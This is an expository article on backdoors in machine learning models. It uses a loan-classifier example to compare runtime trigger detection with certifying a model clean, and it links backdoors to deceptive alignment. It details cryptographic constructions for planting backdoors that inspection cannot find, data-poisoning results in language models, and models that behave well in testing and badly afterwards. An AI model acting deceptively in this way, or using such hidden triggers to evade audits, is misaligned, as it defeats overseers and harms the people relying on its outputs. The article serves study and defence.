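# Detecting a triggered input at runtime versus certifying that a model has no backdoor

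## Backdoors, triggers and the two questions a defender can ask

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a change that makes the model behave differently on certain rare inputs and almost exactly as before on all others. The trigger is the input, or the feature of an input, that sets off the different behaviour. A defender can examine the whole model to try to determine whether it has a backdoor, or use the model and check each input for a trigger as it arrives. Since 2022, researchers have proved theorems about both tasks using tools from cryptography and learning theory. The theorems also interest people who study the safety of advanced AI, because a system that behaved well in training and badly afterwards would look, from outside, much like a model with a backdoor.

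### The loan classifier

A model here is a function that takes an input and returns an output. In a neural network, a long list of numbers called weights determines the function, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. A classifier is a model whose output is one of a few categories, such as "approve" or "deny".

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the danger with a bank that pays an outside company, "Snoogle", to train a loan classifier. The classifier approves or rejects each loan based on the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank tests the classifier's accuracy on customer files that Snoogle never saw. Snoogle can pass this test with an accurate classifier that also contains a backdoor, so that a tiny change to any customer's file, perhaps in the last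 digits of the requested amount, guarantees approval. It can then sell customers a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them which digits to change.

A simple construction from the same paper shows how a trigger can be easy to produce yet almost never turn up by accident. Suppose a customer's file reaches the network as a long row of numbers, some positive and some negative. Snoogle divides the row into n groups and picks a secret list of n bits. For each group, the network checks whether the count of non-negative numbers is odd or even and compares the result with the corresponding bit. If all n groups match, the network outputs whatever answer one designated entry in the file encodes. Otherwise it answers normally. Any given file matches a randomly chosen list with probability 2<sup>-n</sup>, which for n = 100 is about one in 10<sup>30</sup>. But a person who knows the list can make any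 file match by flipping the sign of at most one number in each group.

### Notation

The usual symbols come from Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, a paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety. They write D for the distribution of ordinary inputs, which in the example says how likely each possible file is to reach the bank in the normal course of business. The original function f is the classifier that an honest trainer would have delivered. The backdoored function f\* is the one that Snoogle delivers, and x\* is a trigger. Two conditions tie these together:

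- P<sub>x∼D</sub>( f\*(x) ≠ f(x) ) ≤ ε
- f\*(x\*) ≠ f(x\*)

The first means that the two functions differ on an input drawn from D with probability at most ε, the disagreement rate. The second means that they differ on the trigger.

A small ε defeats the bank's test. If f and f\* disagree on one ordinary file in a million and the bank tries 10,000 files, it has about a 1% chance of including even one on which they disagree. The bank also wouldn't recognise that file, because it never receives f to compare with f\*, and a single wrong approval would look like an ordinary classifier mistake.

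Most of the theory treats functions with only two possible outputs, 0 and 1. ARC's companion article, *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, says that this makes no fundamental difference to how to interpret the results, since one can read a larger model's output one bit at a time.

### Two questions

When Snoogle delivers the classifier, the bank can ask whether the model has a backdoor. At that point it has the model and perhaps a stock of ordinary files, but no file it has special reason to suspect. This is whole-model detection, which ARC calls static detection. Each time a customer applies, the bank can also ask whether that customer's file is triggering a backdoor. It then has the model, the stock of ordinary files, the customer's file and the model's answer to it. This is runtime detection, which ARC calls dynamic detection. Christiano and colleagues study it as a game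 in which a defender must tell a triggered input from an innocent one.

If the correct answer to the whole-model question is "no", then no file the bank ever processes can trigger a backdoor. A correct "no" at runtime covers only the file being checked. A correct "yes" at runtime answers both questions, because an input can trigger a backdoor only if the model has one.

The consequences of a mistake also differ. If the bank inspects the classifier on delivery and wrongly passes it, every customer who buys the profile-cleaning service gets a loan for as long as the bank keeps the model. If the bank wrongly rejects a sound classifier, it has to pay to train another. At runtime, each mistake does less harm. A missed trigger means one bad loan, and a false alarm sends one honest applicant to a human loan officer. But the bank now checks every applicant, so a detector that wrongly flags one honest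 file in a thousand delays a thousand people in every million.

The detector can also miss many files in the same way. If Snoogle learns what sort of altered file gets past the detector, it can sell that alteration repeatedly, and the bank ends up about as badly off as if it had botched the inspection. The comparison also assumes that a single loan matters little. Where a single answer could do irreparable harm, one miss may be as bad as a failed inspection.

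Christiano and colleagues argue that runtime detection is enough when the attacker gets only one opportunity to modify the model. The bank attaches its detector after Snoogle has modified the model, which in effect makes the bank the last to modify it. The bank would lose that advantage if Snoogle could later send an update that replaced the whole system, including the detector.

### What the defender can see and compute

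How hard either question is depends on the defender's access to the model. With black-box access, the bank can only submit files and read the answers. With white-box access, it has the model's full description, which for a neural network means all the weights and how the units connect. Goldwasser and colleagues and Christiano and colleagues use these terms for the defender's access, though writers on backdoors often use them for the attacker's. A third kind of access, weaker than both, gives the defender only averages, such as the overall error rate.

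In the construction with the secret list, a bank that can only submit files would have to try roughly 2<sup>n</sup> of them before it could expect to find a match. If the bank can read the network, it will find the extra machinery beside the original classifier, and can even learn from it how to clean profiles itself.

Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* links the two kinds of access to two reasons for outsourcing training. A company without machine learning expertise hands over its data and tests the model it gets back as a black box. A company that lacks only the computing power can specify the model's design and training procedure, then inspect the weights.

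A defender with access to a model also needs enough time to use it. Theorists usually count a procedure as feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n<sup>2</sup> or n<sup>3</sup>. For n = 100, n<sup>3</sup> is a million steps, which a computer finishes at once, while 2<sup>n</sup> is about 10<sup>30</sup>, which is out of reach. The convention is rough, since a procedure that takes n<sup>100</sup> steps is polynomial but useless. In *Lecture 2*, notes for a cryptography course at MIT, Kalai (2025) admits that this notion of "feasible" is far from what is feasible in reality. Practitioners prefer concrete limits, such as assuming that an adversary can carry out at most 2<sup>128</sup> operations, but theorists keep to polynomial time because it makes general proofs much easier.

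A probability is negligible, or too small to matter, if it eventually falls below 1/p(n) for every polynomial p as n grows. For example, 2<sup>-n</sup> is negligible, but 1/n<sup>2</sup> is not. Kalai says that an event of negligible probability looks to a polynomial-time procedure as if it never happened.

With these two notions one can say exactly what it means for a backdoor to escape inspection. Training involves random choices, so an honest trainer's method produces a range of possible models, and so does Snoogle's. Take any polynomial-time procedure A, give it a model drawn from one range or the other, and let it output 1 when its verdict is "backdoored". The two ranges are computationally indistinguishable if, for every such A, the gap

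| Pr[ A(honest model) = 1 ] − Pr[ A(backdoored model) = 1 ] |

is negligible. A procedure that cries "backdoored" every time has a gap of zero, and so has one that tosses a coin. The definition therefore requires that no feasible procedure does noticeably better than these.

Two models can be different even if no one can tell them apart in practice. Mathematicians can build pairs of probability distributions that differ in important ways but that no known feasible method can distinguish. Goldwasser and colleagues used such pairs to prove that, for certain simple networks, even white-box inspection cannot reveal a backdoor.

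Proofs of this kind rest on unproven assumptions that certain problems are hard. Kalai explains that an encryption scheme with this sort of security cannot exist if P = NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Proving a scheme secure without such assumptions would therefore settle one of the most famous open questions in computer science. Researchers continually test the assumptions. One of the constructions in Goldwasser and colleagues' paper relies on the hardness of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports on four papers about lattice-based encryption that the AI company Anthropic released at the end of November 2026. One describes a new line of attack for quantum computers that poses no immediate threat to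 encryption in use, and the other three support the security of lattice-based systems.

### Backdoors as a model of deceptive alignment

ARC came to backdoors through a different worry. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, introduced the term "deceptive alignment" for a trained system that has a goal other than the one its developers intended, and that knows enough about the intended goal to appear better suited to it than it is. In ARC's account, such a system might work out what its training rewards and perform well by that standard, unless it came across clues that it was no longer in training. Tests that resemble training would then show nothing wrong. This is the bank's predicament, and the terms carry over:

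| Term | Loan classifier | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs, D | Files that customers normally submit | Inputs that the system meets in training |
| Original function, f | The classifier an honest trainer would deliver | A model that cooperates everywhere |
| Backdoored function, f\* | Snoogle's classifier | The deceptively aligned model |
| Trigger, x\* | A "cleaned" file | An input with clues that training is over |
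| Origin of the hidden behaviour | Snoogle | Ordinary training |

Runtime detection has a natural place in this picture, since a developer can run a monitor alongside a model in use.

The main difference, shown in the last row of the table, is that no attacker plants the behaviour in deceptive alignment. Applying the theory means treating the training process as an adversary, which can make defence look harder or easier than it is. A theorem that some attacker can always hide a backdoor concerns the cleverest possible attacker, and ordinary training may never produce anything so well hidden. Theorems that a defender can win have to restrict the attacker in ways that training may not satisfy. ARC makes much the same point, that an adversary without constraints always wins and any particular constraint may be unrealistic. The developer does have one advantage over the bank, which is that it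 can watch the whole of training and knows what data went into it.

Triggers that nobody designed do occur, at least in a cruder form. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on recipes in which the fish dishes, a fifth of the total, contained a poisonous ingredient and the other dishes were harmless. They then asked it questions unrelated to recipes. The model never gave a harmful or malicious answer when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but it gave one 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, they trained models first on insecure computer code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models could then pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues reminiscent of the insecure code.

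This falls well short of deceptive alignment. The researchers chose the harmful data, and a model can respond to the word "fishing" without reasoning about whether training is over. But they did not intend fishing trips to trigger bad advice on other subjects. The models extended the pattern to those subjects on their own, and the ordinary versions of the test questions did not reveal it.

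## What certifying a model free of backdoors would require

A tester who asked only about road trips would never have found the fishing trigger. To certify that a model has no backdoor, a defender has to rule out every such surprise, including those that nobody has thought to look for. Certification is therefore a claim about all possible inputs, and it is easy to confuse with four other claims:

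| Name | Claim | What else it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | No input activates hidden behaviour | The model has no backdoor, and no input is a trigger |
| Reconstruction | This rule decides which inputs are triggers | Whether any given input is a trigger |
| Elicitation | This input, which the defender produced, is a trigger | The model has a backdoor |
| Runtime detection | This input, which a user submitted, is a trigger | The model has a backdoor |
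| Whole-model detection | This model is distinguishable from a clean one | Nothing about any particular input |

Certification denies what the other four assert. A single trigger refutes it, however the defender came by that trigger.

Of the other four, reconstruction helps a defender most, because a bank that knows the rule can apply it to each file as it arrives. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that defenders need the rule because an attacker who can generate fresh triggers will make them faster than anyone can block them one by one. But knowing the rule does not always let the bank produce a trigger. One of the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues describe responds only to inputs that carry a valid digital signature, a string that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can make. A bank that inspects the network can find the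 signature check, so it knows that there is a backdoor and what triggers it, but it cannot feasibly forge a signature. Having one trigger usually doesn't reveal the rule, either. A single "cleaned" loan file proves that the backdoor exists but may not show which of the file's digits matter.

Whole-model detection establishes the least. An inspector might recognise Snoogle's work by some oddity in the weights without learning which files the oddity affects.

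Any workable method of certification would, however, also be a method of whole-model detection. Suppose a procedure C outputs 1 when it issues a certificate. It issues one for at least half of honest models and almost never for a backdoored model. Then

Pr[ C(honest model) = 1 ] − Pr[ C(backdoored model) = 1 ]

is about 1/2 or more, which is far from negligible, so C tells the two kinds of model apart. It follows that where honest and backdoored models are computationally indistinguishable, no feasible procedure can issue certificates that are both reliable and common enough to be useful. Goldwasser and colleagues draw this conclusion about certificates of robustness, which promise that no small change to an input will change the answer. If an attacker can hide a backdoor in a robust training method, some classifiers will look exactly like robust ones even though every input has a close neighbour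 that they get wrong.

Even if a backdoor is detectable, we may not be able to certify that a model is free of it. A detector that picks the backdoored model out of a pair 60% of the time is enough to show that the backdoor is detectable, but it is too unreliable to certify a model.

### Hidden compared with what?

Certifying a model means showing that f\*(x) = f(x) for every input x, where f is the original function and f\* is the backdoored one. The bank cannot check this without f, and if it had f it would use that instead. The two conditions that define a backdoor are that f and f\* rarely disagree and that they disagree on the trigger. Both still hold if the functions are swapped, so the conditions don't determine which function is the original. Something outside the pair has to determine which behaviour is correct, either a reference model (or a population of them) or a specification.

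Goldwasser and colleagues use as their reference the range of models an honest trainer's method would produce. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) allows the reference to be any population of classifiers that function cleanly, even one the researchers built by hand. The paper argues that this looser choice does not weaken its guarantee, which depends only on an inspector's verdicts. An inspector who rejects the backdoored models will also reject nearly as many clean ones from the hand-built population. That is correct, but an inspector may be willing to reject clean models of a kind nobody would train in practice, and can then reject both.

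A reference drawn from ordinary training raises a different problem, because anything ordinary training produces then counts as clean. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels alone. A classifier trained on the result became more likely to answer "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. That is a backdoor by most definitions, although every altered photograph was a plausible picture of a cat in a hat. They also found that classifiers trained on the unaltered photographs will call many things a tennis ball if someone adds a tennis ball to the picture. An attacker could exploit this tendency just as well, but it would not count as a departure from ordinary training.

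Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors is an ill-defined task unless the defender assumes something about the data or the attack. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They measure a feature's strength by how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when the training set contains one more such example. To illustrate the measure, they planted a small red square in 1% of a set of small images and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the set. Their assumption gives "backdoor" a fixed meaning, but not quite the usual one, because the method will flag a natural feature if it is stronger than the planted one. They accept this because the natural feature would make a better trigger.

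The alternative is to write down what the system should do. *Backdoors*, by Thomas and Francillon, takes this approach to conventional software. It describes a program as a set of states with transitions between them, and defines a backdoor as something intentional that appears in the developer's version and in the actual program but not in the version the user expects. Users expect different things, so a maintenance login may be a backdoor to one customer and a documented feature to another.

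Even for a program with a simple purpose, the specification is hard to get right. In *Differential Property Monitoring for Backdoor Detection*, Brechelmacher, Ničković and colleagues (2025) tried to write one that would catch the backdoor in xz, a Linux compression tool. The backdoor let anyone with a particular private key take over machines through SSH, the standard program for remote login. They started from the principle that every privileged access requires permission. For SSH, this meant that no session could start until the login routine had succeeded. This rule missed the backdoor because the attacker's commands ran during the login routine, before any session had started. Counting shell commands as privileged access fixed the problem. They then considered monitoring a more trustworthy component that checks public keys, but the rule would then have reported a backdoor whenever someone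 logged in with a password.

Nobody can state in a sentence which loans to approve, the way they can state what a login program is for. That is much of the reason people train a classifier to make loan decisions.

### What an actual certificate covers

Researchers can certify small networks against narrow kinds of backdoor. Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, studied networks that read handwritten digits. They had no clean network to compare against, so they specified that no small stamp, pasted in the same place on every image, should make the network give one chosen answer at least 90% of the time.

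One method combines proof with sampling. It draws five images at random and computes bounds on how the network could respond to all possible stamps at once. A constraint solver then searches for a stamp that would work on all five images. If a stamp with a 90% success rate existed, it would work on all five about 0.9<sup>5</sup> = 59% of the time, so the solver could rule out every stamp in at most 41% of draws. If it rules them all out clearly more often than that, no such stamp exists, subject to a small chance of statistical error. For a network with three hidden layers of ten units each, ruling out such a stamp took 95 draws for the digit 0 and 188 for the digit 2.

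The certificate does not cover a stamp that works 80% of the time. It also generally does not cover triggers that vary from one input to the next, such as Snoogle's secret list, where the signs that need flipping differ from file to file. Pham and Sun expect certifying against varying triggers to be much harder. It includes proving that no small change to an image alters the answer, which is already difficult. They also found stamps with fairly high success rates for some networks they had trained without any backdoor. A certifier that refused those networks would be following its specification, even though nobody had attacked them.

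### What testing can establish

Testing needs no proof about the inside of the network and works on models of any size. Suppose the disagreement rate ε is one in a million and the bank tries a million random files. The chance that it misses every disagreement is

(1 − 10<sup>-6</sup>)<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%,

so it meets at least one about 63% of the time. This is the best case, because ε is only an upper limit and Snoogle can keep the true rate far below it, as it does with the secret list. The bank must also recognise a disagreement when it meets one.

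Suppose, generously, that the bank can recognise every failure, and that it runs N tests and finds none. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/N. The bank can then say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/N, or three in a million after a million tests without a failure.

That bound applies to files drawn at random from the same distribution as the tests. A customer of the profile-cleaning service instead submits a file that Snoogle has built to trigger the backdoor, and it may work every time. If the bank tested more ordinary files, the bound would shrink, but the customer's file would be just as likely to work.

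Certification is harder for AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and act over many steps. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a trigger might depend on the date, the language, a tool's permissions, several turns of conversation or a stored memory that the test environment lacks. The paper cites a backdoor called Back-Reveal that lowered a model's score on MT-Bench, a standard test of conversation, by less than 1%. It also notes that clean weights don't guarantee that the whole agent is clean, because an attacker can put malicious instructions in a startup file or in documents the agent consults. A certificate for an agent would have to cover those as well.

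### Why a perfect runtime detector would not be enough

Even if the bank had a detector that judged every file correctly, certifying the classifier would require running the detector on every possible file, or showing in some other way that it would never raise an alarm. Running it on every file is infeasible because there are too many. For the digit images in Pham and Sun's experiments, which are only 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades of grey, there are about 10<sup>1888</sup> possibilities.

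Searching more cleverly can also be infeasible. Suppose the bank finds an extra branch in the classifier. The branch takes 100 bits of the file, uses a formula G to stretch them to 200 bits, and approves the loan if the result equals a 200-bit string y stored in the weights. The bank has a perfect runtime detector for this branch, because it can make the same comparison. If Snoogle produced y by applying G to a secret string, a file with that string in those 100 bits is a trigger. If Snoogle chose y at random, there is almost certainly no trigger, because G can produce at most 2<sup>100</sup> of the 2<sup>200</sup> possible strings. Cryptographers believe that for some choices of G, called pseudorandom generators, no feasible procedure can tell these two cases apart. The bank could then judge any file it receives correctly and still not know whether a trigger exists.

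Here the bank could cut out the suspicious branch, but that would be a repair, and it is possible only because the branch is so easy to see.

### Proving how the model was trained

Another way to certify a model is to verify how it was trained instead of inspecting the finished model. If "clean" is defined as "produced by the agreed training method", a proof that Snoogle trained the model with that method shows that the model is clean, without a search for triggers.

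Cryptographers can build such proofs. Snoogle first publishes a commitment to its data and weights, which fixes them without disclosing them. It then gives a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the bank that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *ZKBoost* (2026) does this for a popular method based on decision trees and sets out three requirements for the proof. An honest trainer must always be able to produce one, anyone who produces one must know a dataset from which the agreed method derives that model, and the proof must reveal nothing about the dataset or the model beyond the commitments. For neural networks, *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) has the trainer also commit to the order of the training examples, then prove that each adjustment of the weights followed the training rules.

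Whether a trainer's proof rules out a backdoor depends on what it proves. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) prevents the trainer of a large language model from swapping in other weights or claiming a score on public data that the committed weights do not achieve. But a backdoored model scores almost the same as a clean one, so proving the score does not rule out a backdoor.

Training usually starts from random numbers, which are another weak point because one of Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions plants a backdoor by tampering only with these numbers. Snoogle could therefore run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, prove that it had done so, and still deliver a backdoored model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the bank supply the random numbers, that Snoogle prove it sampled them properly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. In each case, producing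 the proof takes considerably more work than the training.

Cryptography can force a party to follow a protocol but cannot force it to supply honest data, as Vafa, Alam and Saalmann (2026) explain in *Backdoors in ML*, lecture notes from MIT. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), which certifies claims about a model relative to a committed dataset, therefore excludes attacks in which the provider chooses or forges that dataset. According to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), Souly and colleagues found that only about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models with up to 13 billion parameters.

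A proof of training rules out only some of the ways information about a trigger can get into a model. Kaneko lists six: the labels of poisoned examples, training inputs tailored to the trigger, the random numbers used in training, the weights themselves, a secret supplied while the model is in use, and an outside service that the model consults. A proof of training with trustworthy random numbers blocks tampering with those numbers and with the weights. It does not check whether the labels and inputs were poisoned, and it cannot cover the secret or the outside service, which come into play only after training has finished.

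How much this matters depends on what the bank outsources. If it has its own data and training method and only rents computers, a proof of training protects it against a dishonest Snoogle, and the remaining danger is that someone else poisoned the bank's data. If it relies on Snoogle to choose the data and method, the proof shows only that Snoogle trained the model with the data and method it chose. Goldwasser and colleagues leave that case open. The proof doesn't help against deceptive alignment, because the hidden behaviour would come from training that was carried out honestly.

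## Backdoors that inspection of the model cannot reveal

If backdoored models are indistinguishable from clean ones, no feasible procedure can reliably certify that a model has no backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that an attacker can create such backdoored models. One of their constructions works on any classifier, but it hides the backdoor only from a defender who cannot inspect the model. The other hides it even from a defender who has the weights and the training data, but works only for certain simple training methods.

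### A backdoor as a pair of algorithms

An honest trainer runs a procedure called Train, which takes data and returns a classifier f. Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms, Backdoor and Activate. Snoogle runs Backdoor in place of Train and gets a classifier f\* and a secret key. Activate takes the key and an input x, and returns a new input x\* such that

- x\* is within a fixed small distance of x
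- f\*(x\*) ≠ f\*(x)

In the loan example, Activate is the profile-cleaning service. It works on any customer's file, so Snoogle doesn't have to decide in advance whom to help.

The second condition compares f\* at two inputs instead of comparing it with f, because Snoogle need not build f\* by altering a particular honest classifier f. The second construction has no such f, only the range of classifiers that honest training might have produced.

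The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every data distribution, the classifiers that Backdoor returns are computationally indistinguishable from those that Train returns. It is white-box undetectable if this holds for tests that can inspect the classifier's full description, and black-box undetectable if it holds for tests that can only query the classifier. Under either version, f\* must be about as accurate as a classifier returned by Train, since otherwise the bank could tell the two apart by measuring their error rates.

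Goldwasser and colleagues also define non-replicability. A backdoor is non-replicable if someone without the key, such as a Snoogle customer, can submit as many files as they like to the cleaning service and study the results without getting any noticeable help in producing a new trigger.

### Adding a signature check to any model

The first construction responds to digital signatures. Each signature is made for a particular message with a secret signing key, and anyone can check it with a public verification key. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly forge a signature on a new message, even after seeing valid signatures on many messages of their choice.

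Snoogle takes an honest classifier f and treats each file as having three parts: the bulk of the file w, a single bit y, and a string σ of n bits. The last two occupy places where small changes attract no notice, such as the final digits of amounts. The backdoored classifier is

- f\*(w, y, σ) = y, if σ is a valid signature of (w, y)
- f\*(w, y, σ) = f(w, y, σ), otherwise

To clean a file, Snoogle sets y to "approve", signs (w, y) and replaces σ with the signature. This changes at most n + 1 bits. Unlike the network with the secret list, this one contains only the verification key, which doesn't help anyone clean files.

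A bank that can only submit files gets the same answers from f and f\* unless it submits a validly signed file, which would require forging a signature. The backdoor is therefore black-box undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that reading the weights would not help the bank find even one input on which f and f\* differ. The backdoor is also non-replicable, because a new trigger needs a new signature.

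All of this assumes that one-way functions exist, which is about the weakest assumption cryptography ever makes. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying large prime numbers is a familiar candidate, because a computer can multiply two of them quickly, but no one knows a feasible way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product.

Further training by the bank would typically not remove the backdoor. Training usually works by gradient descent, which changes each weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the errors. The signature check rejects every file the bank can produce, and it typically still does so after a slight change to one of its weights, so gradient descent leaves those weights unchanged. Goldwasser and colleagues show that Snoogle can protect the entire network in this way by running three copies of it side by side and outputting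 the majority vote. A small change to any one weight affects at most one copy, which cannot change the vote, so gradient descent leaves all the weights unchanged.

*Backdoors in ML Models*, lecture notes from MIT (Choi and Wu, 2026), notes that the construction is not white-box undetectable, because a bank with the weights can see the signature check. Snoogle can make the check less conspicuous by using a lattice-based signature scheme that Goldwasser and colleagues describe. The scheme's check fits into a network four layers deep, so adding it to a deep classifier need not add layers. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that the result would look more like a naturally trained network, but they could not prove that it hides the backdoor.

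### What changes when the defender has a trigger

Suppose the bank has found the signature check but cannot activate it, and a customer then submits a cleaned file. The bank runs the classifier, sees the signature check succeed, and knows that the file is a trigger. An honest customer's file has only a negligible chance of containing a valid signature, so false alarms are not a concern.

The bank can do this because, at runtime, it only has to check a signature that Snoogle has already produced. Checking a signature is easy, even though finding a valid one without the key is infeasible.

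A trigger can help even a bank that cannot read the model. Choi and Wu suggest comparing the classifier's answer on a file with its answers on slightly altered copies. Almost any alteration to a signed file spoils the signature, so the classifier would approve the file itself and go back to its honest answer on nearly all the copies. But the bank has to decide how much to alter the file, and Snoogle can build a backdoor that withstands any amount it anticipates. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes, which let a receiver recover a message from a damaged copy, would make the signature survive such changes. (They consider a similar procedure, randomised smoothing, as a way to correct the answer without raising an alarm.)

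The example makes runtime defense look easier than it is, because the signature check is a separate component with an obvious purpose. The second construction has no such component.

### Tampering only with the random numbers

Random Fourier Features is a training method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007 as a cheap approximation to a slower family of methods. It produces a network with one hidden layer of m units. For each unit, the trainer draws a vector g<sub>i</sub> of random numbers from a bell curve, along with a random offset b<sub>i</sub>, and never changes them afterwards. Given a file x, which is a row of d numbers, the unit computes

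φ<sub>i</sub>(x) = cos( 2π( ⟨g<sub>i</sub>, x⟩ + b<sub>i</sub> ) )

Here ⟨g<sub>i</sub>, x⟩ is the sum you get by multiplying each entry of g<sub>i</sub> by the matching entry of x. Training chooses only a weight w<sub>i</sub> for each unit. The classifier approves the loan if the total Σ w<sub>i</sub>φ<sub>i</sub>(x) is positive.

The cosine returns to the same value whenever the quantity ⟨g<sub>i</sub>, x⟩ + b<sub>i</sub> rises by 1, and it changes sign whenever that quantity rises by ½. Snoogle exploits this. It picks a secret vector s and draws each g<sub>i</sub> so that ⟨g<sub>i</sub>, s⟩ is very close to a whole number plus a half. To clean a file, it adds s:

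x\* = x + s

Suppose that for some unit the quantity is 0.1, so that the cosine is 0.81, and that ⟨g<sub>i</sub>, s⟩ = 3.5. On the cleaned file the quantity is 3.6 and the cosine is −0.81. The cosine changes sign in this way at every unit, so the total also changes sign and the decision flips. Because ⟨g<sub>i</sub>, s⟩ is only approximately a whole number plus a half, the proof assumes that no file's total is extremely close to zero.

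The flip does not depend on the weights w<sub>i</sub>, so Snoogle needs to tamper only with the random numbers in the first layer. For any whole number c, Snoogle can also choose an s that changes only about d<sup>1/c</sup> of the file's entries. If the file has 10,000 entries and c = 2, s changes about 100 of them.

### Why the bank cannot see the tampering

Each g<sub>i</sub> is a point in d-dimensional space. The honest points form a round cloud, while Snoogle's lie in thin parallel layers perpendicular to s, which is why cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Someone who knows s can project the points onto it and see the gaps between the layers. The projection looks like an ordinary bell curve in almost any other direction.

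The construction relies on the assumption that a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE) is hard. A solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a random vector whose entries are drawn from a bell curve and z is a number between 0 and 1. The solver must tell whether the z's are also random or each is the fractional part of γ⟨y, u⟩ plus a small random error, where u is a secret direction and γ is a fixed number. In the second case, keeping only the y's whose z is near ½ gives the pancakes.

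Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, explain why cryptographers trust this assumption. Joan Bruna, Oded Regev and two others proved that a feasible method for solving CLWE would give a feasible quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems, such as estimating the shortest distance between two points of a lattice. Such problems are easy in two dimensions, but researchers believe they are infeasible in many dimensions, even for quantum computers. The proof also shows that solving CLWE for a typical secret would solve these problems for every lattice, including the hardest. Later work derived the hardness of CLWE from that of Learning With Errors, an older problem about whole numbers that underlies much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

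If no feasible method can distinguish pancakes from ordinary random vectors, none can distinguish Snoogle's classifiers from honestly trained ones. Suppose the bank had a feasible detector for Snoogle's classifiers. A codebreaker could take a batch of vectors of unknown origin, use them as the first layer of a network, train the output weights in the usual way and run the detector on the result. The network would be exactly what Snoogle produces if the vectors were pancakes, and exactly what an honest trainer produces otherwise. The detector's output would therefore identify the vectors, which would contradict the assumption. The argument doesn't depend on how the detector works, so it also covers methods not yet invented. It holds even if Snoogle hands over the training data and all its supposedly random numbers.

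Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks whose hidden units output ⟨g<sub>i</sub>, x⟩ when it is positive and zero otherwise. The classifier approves a file if the average output exceeds a threshold. Snoogle draws the g<sub>i</sub> so that they vary a little more than they should along one secret direction, and adding a multiple of that direction to a file raises the average. This backdoor can turn a denial into an approval but not the reverse. The construction relies on a different assumption, that a hidden group of mutual acquaintances is hard to find in a large random social network when the group is much smaller than the square root of the population.

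The attack is easy to carry out. Collins and colleagues built the Random Fourier Features version with two standard Python libraries. Their statistical tests found no difference between backdoored and clean models, either in the first-layer vectors or in behaviour. This is only weak evidence that the backdoor is undetectable, because the theorem concerns every feasible procedure and they tried only a handful. They also drew most of their vectors by an approximate method, although they built an exact one too.

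### Robust and fragile models that look the same

An adversarial example is an input that a classifier gets wrong even though it gets a nearly identical input right. Most classifiers have them even without tampering. Choi and Wu give a geometric reason. Suppose the inputs are strings of n bits, all equally likely, and the classifier is wrong on 1% of them. Then almost every input can be turned into one the classifier gets wrong by flipping at most a few times √n bits. For n = 10,000, the inequality they use implies that at most 300 flips are needed for at least 98% of inputs. A backdoor can make the number of flips needed much smaller, so that it grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n.

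If a training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples within some useful distance, a malicious trainer could still add a signature check to one of them. Every input would then have a close neighbour that gets whatever answer the trainer wants. Even a skilful tester with access to the weights would find no adversarial examples in the classifier, with or without the signature check, so a failed search is not evidence of robustness.

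This tester could still reject the second classifier after seeing the signature check. If the backdoor were white-box undetectable, the tester would have no feasible way to tell the fragile model from the robust one. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this would apply to any robust training method with such a backdoor, including methods not yet developed.

The conclusion is conditional, though, and the paper does not give an example of a perfectly robust method that has a white-box undetectable backdoor. Random Fourier Features isn't one, because its classifiers can have natural adversarial examples. Conversely, if a defender can feasibly certify most of a method's models, that method cannot have an undetectable backdoor of the kind the certificate rules out.

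### What the theorems do not cover

The theorems apply only to defenders with limited computing power, because the pancakes leave a statistical trace that a bank would find if it could try every direction. The proofs also describe what happens as the problem grows, but they don't establish how large a network has to be before its backdoor is safe from a determined inspector. Snoogle faces a trade-off, because a secret vector that touches fewer entries of the file relies on a smaller lattice problem, which is easier to solve.

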